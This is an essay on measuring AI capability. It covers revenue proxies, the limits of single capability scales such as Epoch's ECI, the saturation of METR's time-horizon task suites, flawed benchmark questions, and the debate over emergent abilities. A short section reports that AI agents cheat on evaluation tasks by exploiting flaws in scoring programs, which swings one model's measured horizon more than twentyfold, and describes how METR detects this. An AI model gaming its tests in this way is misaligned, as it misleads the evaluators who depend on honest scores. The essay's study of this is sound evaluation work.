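We could try to remove the limit by converting the share into a productivity gain. If AI takes over a share s of a fixed amount of work and people do the rest, the same people can get through 1/(1 − s) times as much. A share of 26% gives a factor of 1.35, 90% gives 10 and 99% gives 100. The factor has no maximum, but the calculation assumes that supervision takes no time and that the company would have done the same work without AI.

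The share of work done by AI may be a poor guide to useful output. One guess, in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. According to a comment on the same blog, any "fraction of work done by AIs" also ignores how AI changes the work that a company chooses to do. If researchers use agents to run thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, the share of work that AI leads will rise much faster than useful output.

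### What a dollar measures

Revenue can also mislead as a measure of capability. It is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of a fixed capability has been falling. If a developer cuts its price to a tenth and customers use five times as much, its revenue halves even though its output is five times larger. Revenue can rise for years after a model stops improving, as more companies learn to use it. It depends on capital too, since a company with too few chips has to turn customers away, while one with generous investors can sell below cost to attract them.

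Correcting revenue for falling prices would again require a measure of capability, which revenue was supposed to replace. The expenditure horizon avoids some of these difficulties because it uses a fixed problem and doesn't require adoption. It still depends on wages and the rental price of chips, so comparing horizons from different years would require holding both constant.

A more modest defence is that money is the least bad unit available, as long as we don't treat it as a measure of ability. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. The results would also be easier to interpret. Most people know what it would mean for pay in their trade to fall by half, but few could say whether an ECI of 200 should worry them. Economic measures also reflect the difficulties of ordinary work that tests tend to leave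 out. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI can handle in OpenAI's internal research has grown far more slowly than benchmark trends predict.

But economic measures don't all show the same trend. AI companies' revenue and spending on equipment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect. Revenue can also greatly exaggerate a developer's lead, because if two models cost the same, the slightly better one may win nearly all the customers. And sales revenue leaves out models that developers keep for internal use and dangerous abilities they withhold from public versions.

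## The case that no single scale will do

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single number to replace parameter counts and saturated tests, as each proposal so far would do. They argue that we can often tell which of two models is better, but not by how much. They also argue that AI systems have many abilities, so any single number depends on how much weight each ability gets.

### Order without distance

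Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that present measures of capability can only rank systems, while common claims about AI progress require more. "AI is hitting a wall" and "this model was a big leap" are claims about rates and sizes, so they need an interval scale. Claims of exponential growth need a ratio scale.

The numbers are usually sound, but inferring capability from them is difficult and takes two steps. We first have to infer something about the thing measured from the measurement, and then use that to infer something about what we care about.

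Suppose one pupil scores 6/10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4/10. The first is probably better at mathematics. This inference only requires that scores generally rise with skill at answering such questions, and that this skill generally rises with mathematical ability. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics, and we can't say that the gap between the two is twice the gap between the second pupil and a third who scored 3/10. Such claims would require both relationships to be almost as exact as physical laws.

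Lewis compares test scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of the true scale and squashes others. The right correction may depend on how the system is used. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability. For a system that proposes scientific breakthroughs, being right 1% of the time could be transformative, and further gains might matter much less.

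*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a hypothetical score from item response theory as an example of an interval scale, because only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Lewis objects that the intervals come from the model's assumptions. For the ECI, Ho and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and they used the logistic curve as a smooth version of this. Equal gains in accuracy in the middle of a benchmark therefore count as roughly equal gains in capability by assumption. Lewis also points out that the results can't confirm the choice of curve, because the straight-line and logistic versions fit about equally well, with one explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other 86.8%.

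Lewis accepts that another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. When he replaced each model's ECI score with its rank, which discards the distances between scores, the two correlated at about 0.97. He does not think this is damning, since evenly spread scores always track their ranks closely. But rank is clearly a bad measure of progress. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a single greatly improved model, but by 100 if it releases 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model.

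### The choice in test theory

Test theory does offer a way to get real intervals. In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, every question has the same discrimination, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 on every question. A test-taker's 50% chance on one question would rise to 73%, and a 10% chance on another would rise to 23%. Chess ratings work in nearly the same way, with opponents in place of questions.

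The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which breaks this rule. One unit of capability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Researchers could try to assemble a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, but they would then need an independent check, because a model will fit data selected to fit it.

Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A model with ten times the odds on coding questions is not necessarily ten times better at coding, because we would still need to know how those odds relate to the ability we care about.

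Mokken scaling makes much weaker assumptions, requiring only that the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. Each question can have a curve of its own shape, which suits AI benchmarks better because their curves vary. But any relabelling of the scale that keeps the models in the same order fits the data equally well, so the scale shows only how the models rank, not how far apart they are.

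| Model | Assumption about the tests | What the scale gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | Same curve and same slope for every question | Equal steps in the log odds of a right answer |
| ECI | Same curve, with a separate slope for each benchmark | Equal steps if the assumed curve is right |
| Mokken | Any curve that never falls as ability rises | Order only |

These problems are older than language models. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, spent decades raising them about psychometrics, the field that measures mental abilities and traits. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes two scientific tasks, first showing that an attribute is a quantity and then finding a way to measure it. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, charges that psychometricians assumed mental attributes are quantities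 without seriously testing this or noticing that they had not.

Defenders of item response theory replied that researchers routinely check its models against data, and that no hypothesis is ever tested alone. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answered that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. *What are we really measuring?*, a critique of psychological scales, concludes that the field has mostly ignored Michell's challenge rather than refuting it.

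One of his puzzles concerns perfectly sharp questions, which every model above a certain ability passes and every model below it fails. A model that passes ten such questions is better than one that passes nine, but the results don't show how far apart they are. It seems odd that a better instrument should fail to measure these intervals. Lewis is not sure the puzzle is fatal, because a sharp question carries less information than a gradual one. But if the intervals come from the pattern of errors, those errors have to reflect ability and not just noise.

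Michell also gives a reason to expect that abilities can be ranked without being quantities. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, he observes that harder mathematics questions require different mental resources from easier ones. A better mathematician may therefore have abilities that a weaker one lacks altogether, rather than just more of the same ability in the way that a longer rod has more length. If AI systems improve in this way too, there may be no hidden quantity for a better index to measure.

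### One factor or many

So far the ranking of the models has not been in question. It becomes doubtful if they have several abilities that don't rise together, because one model can then be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

Psychologists have studied whether a single scale can describe human mental ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. Researchers usually look for such a factor with principal component analysis. In people, it typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

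Language models appear to have an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer asks whether this factor is stable over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond.

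| Models | Number | Share of variation from the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Part of the 90% arises only because later models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, which lowered the share to 77%. The factor remains after this correction, so it is not just a result of models improving over time.

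The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92% to 77% between models of the same period. He attributes it to developers who had followed one recipe and then began to specialise, for example in reasoning or code. This is plausible but not well established. Each period has only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, bringing some tests closer to saturation, which can itself weaken correlations. One of his statistical tests found a significant change in early 2024, but he warns that it can't separate a change in structure from the ordinary trend. For models released after September 2024, the share was 64% on a set of four tests, but he acknowledges that his sample of four models is too small to establish a second factor.

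He also examined what was left after removing the common factor. Seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But negative correlations are almost guaranteed here, whatever the models are like. The five tests contribute nearly equally to the common factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and their average correlation will be close to −0.25. His was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

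Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. An early analysis of 29 models found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits these into finer skills. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who build ability profiles of models, attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. For example, a set without creative tasks could not have revealed the creativity factor that *AGC-Bench* (2026) found across 83 models. That factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

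A strong common factor also doesn't show why abilities rise together. Burnham, of Epoch AI, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham counts the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, the common factor would last only as long as developers kept improving everything together.

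### Why the axis tilts

An index that combines several abilities also depends on how many tests it includes for each. For example, one hypothetical model might score 60 in both coding and science, while another scores 80 in coding and 50 in science.

| Mix of tests | Even model | Coding specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Half coding, half science | 60 | 65 |
| One quarter coding, three quarters science | 60 | 57.5 |

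Two models can trade places in a ranking when the weights on coding and science change, even though neither model has changed. The weights also affect trends. If coding scores improve by ten points a year and science scores by two, an average that weights them equally rises by six points a year, and one that gives coding three quarters of the weight rises by eight. A chart that switches from the first average to the second will get steeper even though neither score is improving any faster.

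The ECI adjusts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, but it treats them all as measures of one ability. Lewis argues that if people add many hard coding benchmarks, a model that is strong at coding will rise above the earlier trend partly because the index now gives more weight to coding. He uses this to question the acceleration reported for 2024.

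Krakauer found that the common factor's direction shifted by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered his data. That is a small change, since the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.99, and most of the shift depends on that one model.

### Profiles and thresholds

People who reject a single scale prefer to describe specific abilities. Lewis, for example, suggests judging whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk by looking at incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and dedicated tests. These are all murky measures, but of something concrete. He falls back on economic indicators to summarize AI in general.

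One option is to publish a separate score for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. But Epoch scales all the domains to rise at the same overall pace, so the scores can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering in the long run. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead fits four abilities and places nine groups of people on the same axes, from the average person to committees of experts. It finds that models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence and would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved those dates by months to years.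 A linear trend along any axis again assumes equal intervals.

Thresholds for specific abilities require much less of a scale. Deciding whether a system can carry out a particular kind of attack, for instance, means knowing which side of a line it falls on, so a scale that only ranks systems is enough.

But some thresholds are about rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a threshold that Anthropic set for AI's contribution to its own research, which depends on "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". A scale that gives only order can't show that a rate has doubled. To apply such thresholds, the paper fits trend lines to benchmark scores, which it calls imperfect but apparently the only viable way to measure speed objectively. A company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research therefore can't simply follow Lewis's advice to stop asking about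 the general rate.

### What a single scale can still do

Epoch AI defends the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the time horizon, because it draws on more varied data. More data would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't show that equal rises in score represent equal progress.

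People's impressions are a rough test of Epoch's claim, and the original version of the index didn't match them well. It scored the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals were only ever products of the model behind the index. The public index now starts at around GPT-4, so it no longer includes the earlier jump.

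Lewis grants that the test shows people can sometimes tell by intuition which of two capability gaps is larger, so we know slightly more than the order of capability levels. For example, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. But he replies that ruling out absurd scales is not enough to determine the right one.

The agreement between benchmarks is better evidence for a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the models they share and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that ranks well in mathematics usually ranks well in coding too. Including models released years apart inflates these figures, because Claude Opus 4.5 would outrank GPT-2 on almost any test. Even so, the correlations are a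 good argument against the view that the abilities being tested have little in common. They don't show that benchmarks agree on the distances between models, since Epoch correlated ranks because it expected the scores to be related in non-linear ways.

The history of temperature is more encouraging. People used thermometers productively long before thermodynamics explained what they were measuring. Mercury and alcohol don't expand quite evenly, so thermometers made with them disagree slightly. Scientists reached a sound scale by correcting instruments and theory against each other. Defenders of psychological measurement also draw on this comparison. *Causal Rasch models*, for example, compares tests of reading ability to a thermometer. Lewis accepts that AI measurement could develop the same way, and notes that AI systems are in some respects easier to study than people because they don't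 tire and researchers can reset them.

But thermometers disagreed only slightly, while AI measures can produce curves of different shapes. Early scientists could also check any thermometer against freezing and boiling water, but AI research has few such fixed points. Human performance could supply some, although METR's contractors were far slower than its maintainers on the same problems.

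## Whether harder tests can keep the existing measures working

A test that no longer separates the best models may simply be too easy, in which case researchers can write harder questions and continue the old curves without a new metric. But the test may also have a problem that harder questions wouldn't fix. METR's time horizons are a good case for comparing these views, because METR extended its task suite twice in 2026 as it ran out of tasks that the strongest models would fail.

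### The first extension

In January METR enlarged its original suite, TH1, from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version TH1.1. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. We would expect this if saturation is just a shortage of hard tasks.

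The improvement didn't last. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated. The table shows 50% horizons on TH1.1. The first four rows date from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
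| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, according to Lee, and the top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than twice that. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to about eight hours or about 20.

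Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean its horizon is better known. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts it already has, so they can't reflect how a model would do on longer tasks that nobody has written.

The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. METR had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks in TH1 but only five of the 31 in TH1.1, and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12 hours literally, though she works at METR and considers its tasks among the best available.

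As METR has argued, errors in the human times seem to affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

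AI wrote nearly all the code for this reanalysis. The reanalysis also doesn't test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, the newest models' measured horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

### Cheating

Longer tasks don't help if an agent passes them by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR runs each agent six times on every task and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating. Several people review the suspicious attempts before METR settles the scores.

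METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

There is no obviously correct way to score a cheating attempt. Counting it as a failure treats the agent as unable to do something it may never have tried to do honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out might make the remaining ones unrepresentative, since agents may cheat most often on the tasks they find hardest.

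Better-designed tasks would reduce cheating. When METR built TH1.1, it changed or dropped some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. But a more capable agent may find flaws that the designers and earlier agents missed, so even with harder tasks, evaluators will still have to decide how to score cheating.

### The November suite

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced another task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks require judgment, which models handle less well than coding.

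*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original study's seven-month doubling time. These figures are second-hand and rounded, and "about a working week" is too vague to compare closely with earlier horizons.

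Astra's results fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. If a 12-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 46 hours in that time, which is close to a 40-hour week. But the same calculation gives 20 hours starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and about 250 hours starting from the top, so almost any plausible result for Astra would have seemed to continue the trend.

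### Whether a new suite measures the same quantity

A longer curve is useful only if its early and late estimates measure the same thing. METR re-ran just 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1, partly because some were no longer available. It did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model act as an agent. The curve from 2019 onward therefore combines old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the later ones.

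The choice of tasks noticeably affected the results for the models that METR re-ran. This table compares an early version of GPT-4 with GPT-5.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth | 26-fold | 61-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 6.2 months | 4.9 months |

The models and their release dates are the same in both columns, yet progress looks considerably faster in the second. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

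METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 an improvement and accepts that the new suite estimates something slightly different. For all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with TH1 to 131 with TH1.1. The new figure is within TH1's margin of error, but METR notes that this margin covers the variation expected if every task were replaced. The two suites share 155 tasks, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop than the margin suggests.

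TH2 could change what is being measured more, because it includes more open-ended work. If an agent does well on week-long tasks with an automatic check but badly on those that need a human judge, its horizon will depend on how many of each kind the suite contains, much as an index depends on its mix of benchmarks.

### The cost of longer tasks

Timing people also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. To time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of expert work. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so this would cost at least $160,000. But nearly half of the human attempts on the longer tasks in the original study failed. If half of the new attempts also failed, and took as long as the successful ones, METR would need to pay for 6,400 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun, that would cost $960,000.

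Recruiting programmers may be harder than paying them. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

The new tasks may not remain useful for long, either. Lee expected that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep the suite useful for at least a couple more years. But a horizon that doubles every seven months would grow from 30 hours to 160 in about 17 months, and one that doubles every 3.6 months would do so in less than nine months.

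Even with unlimited money, METR would eventually run short of time. The best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a person working 40 hours a week can do about 620 hours of work in that time. Once the horizon passes 620 hours, timing one person on one task of that length will take longer than the horizon takes to double. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and the trend continues, this will happen in late 2027.

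Tests without human timing can saturate just as quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

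This test clearly separated Sol from the two later models, but it doesn't show how much better they are, because Sol never succeeded and they always did. The two later models can still be compared by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor took longer and cost more.

Saturation also affects the use of tests as evidence of safety. Developers may cite a model's failures on a test as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. When that test saturates, a harder one can restore the evidence, but only if the model still lacks the ability.

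### Cheaper ways to find room

Experts can estimate how long a task would take, which costs less than timing people. METR already does this for most of its long tasks, but the estimates become harder to check as tasks get longer.

Another option is to keep the same tasks and require more reliable success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to claims that Mythos had "broken" METR's chart by arguing that the tasks leave plenty of room if we require 80% success instead of 50%, and even more if we require 95%.

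Using 80% horizons instead of 50% ones would help for a while. In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew nearly as fast, so they should reach the length of the suite's longest tasks about 2.3 doublings later. That is a little over eight months if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't measure reliable performance, which is a good reason to report a stricter horizon as well. A stricter horizon would postpone saturation but not prevent it, and if the required success rate is as high as 99%, a few broken tasks can distort the result.

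### Broken questions

Faulty questions can lower the highest score a model can get on a test, as they do on MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems in real software, and automatic tests check their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

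That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, no model could score above about 84% by solving problems correctly. The real limit is less exact, because a flawed test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. A model can also pass by reproducing an accepted solution it has memorized. OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a very high score may partly reflect memorization.

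Faulty problems matter more as models improve. Suppose that 82 of the 500 problems are impossible to pass. A model that scores 50% fails 250 problems, and the faulty ones make up about a third of its failures. A model that scores 80% fails only 100, of which 82 are faulty, so further improvement could raise its score by at most 3.6 points.

A time horizon has no maximum score, but broken tasks still affect it. If one task in five is impossible to pass at every length, a model that passes 50% of all tasks at a given length is passing 62.5% of the sound ones. With METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the measured horizon would be about 55% of the true one.

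When METR built TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and changed the definitions of another 40, nearly a third in total. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors and opportunities to cheat. These problems are likely to be worse in harder tests, because fewer people can check them and the designers may not notice a fault until a model gives a correct answer that the scoring rejects.

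### New formats and unsolved problems

Researchers can also change the kind of test. The ARC Prize Foundation made its original visual puzzles harder in ARC-AGI-2, then changed the format in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out their rules. AI systems scored low at launch, but the tasks were not impossible, since people can solve all of them.

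The best model scored 0.50% at launch. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The new format left room for a large improvement, but less than six months after launch, the test was close to saturation with OpenAI's features and far from it with the standard software.

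The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% also can't extend the ARC-AGI-2 curve unless enough models take both tests to link the two scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links other benchmarks this way.

Unsolved problems leave much more room for scores to rise. Astra's score of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is about two of the 68 problems. Unsolved problems also don't need an answer key that could leak, and nobody has to be paid to solve them first. Someone still has to check each proposed proof, although a computer can do much of this if the proof is written in a suitable formal language.

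Unsolved mathematics problems are less useful for plotting capability growth because nobody knows how hard they are. Some may need only a clever combination of known results, while others may need decades of new mathematics. Researchers also can't measure how long these problems take humans, because nobody has solved them.

Each problem is also hard to reuse. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it during training. Removing solved problems avoids this, but probably leaves a harder set, so a later model could score lower despite being better. Researchers can compare models fairly by giving them the same new problems at the same time. To compare models from different years, they would need to run older models on each new batch, which is possible only while those models remain available.

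### What would settle the dispute

Running the same models on TH1.1 and TH2 would test this directly. GPT-5 and o3 would be good choices because their horizons on TH1.1 are only a few hours, and TH1.1 has many tasks of suitable length. If saturation is just a shortage of hard tasks, both suites should give these models about the same horizons, and TH2 should narrow the intervals for the strongest models to roughly the fourfold range seen for GPT-5. If these models' horizons change from one suite to the other by more than random error, TH2 has changed the quantity being measured as well as extending its range.

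METR would also need to time several people on some of the week-long tasks and see whether length still predicts failure. If models succeed less often on automatically checked tasks as the length rises from 40 to 80 to 160 hours, longer tasks could keep the measure working for as long as METR can afford to produce them. If success instead depends mainly on the kind of work, even accurately timed longer tasks won't give models a meaningful overall horizon.

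## Whether exponential growth belongs to AI or to the chosen scale

METR's time horizons rise exponentially, the ECI rises in nearly a straight line, and benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%. A single improvement can produce all three shapes, so although harder tests can extend the curves, they can't show which is the true shape of AI progress.

### One improvement, three curves

Suppose a task consists of steps, and failing any step means failing the task. Three models, released a year apart, complete each step 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. The first model's chance of completing a ten-step task is 0.9^10, or 35%. The longest task it completes half the time has about seven steps (ln 0.5/ln 0.9).

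| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a ten-step test | 35% | 90% | 99% | Flattening |
| Number of nines in the step success rate | 1 | 2 | 3 | Straight |
| Task length completed half the time | 7 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps | Exponential |

We can calculate any row of this table from any other, apart from rounding, so we could not settle whether progress was slowing down or exploding by collecting more data. The rows are useful for different purposes. The third model is little improvement for a buyer who only needs ten-step tasks, but a large one for a buyer who wants to hand over ever longer jobs.

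Fogelson and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why time horizons grow exponentially. When errors are rare, the length of task a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls by a constant factor each year, and the task length rises by that same factor.

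The example assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since given up. A more realistic failure rate would change the numbers in the last row, but the three measures could still have different shapes.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On a hundred-step test, the same three models would score 0.003%, 37% and 90%. The second model would seem to have gained an ability the first lacked.

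Researchers have reported many leaps of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might arrive without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the sudden leaps reported in language models' abilities. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability to give four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. On this measure the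 models improved smoothly.

Small test sets made the leaps look sharper. In the example above, the first model would complete about 3 in every 100,000 hundred-step tasks, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 1,000. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, where over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. To produce a leap themselves, they trained small networks to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

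Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and later researchers found leaps that remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level. The same pattern appeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric that penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities.

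The same paper points out that a continuous metric can show progress where there is none. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to be an improvement, even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

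The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the claim that the leaps disappear when the metric changes. It lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, where a different metric did not make performance predictable.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) partly supports both sides. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting point. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they could see a leap when a failure at one size happens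 to precede a success at the next.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token of the answer. They found the same pattern in a less artificial case. Starting with 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they reset the last layer of each to different random values and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. With the same mixture, a model three times the size consistently scored around 25% or above.

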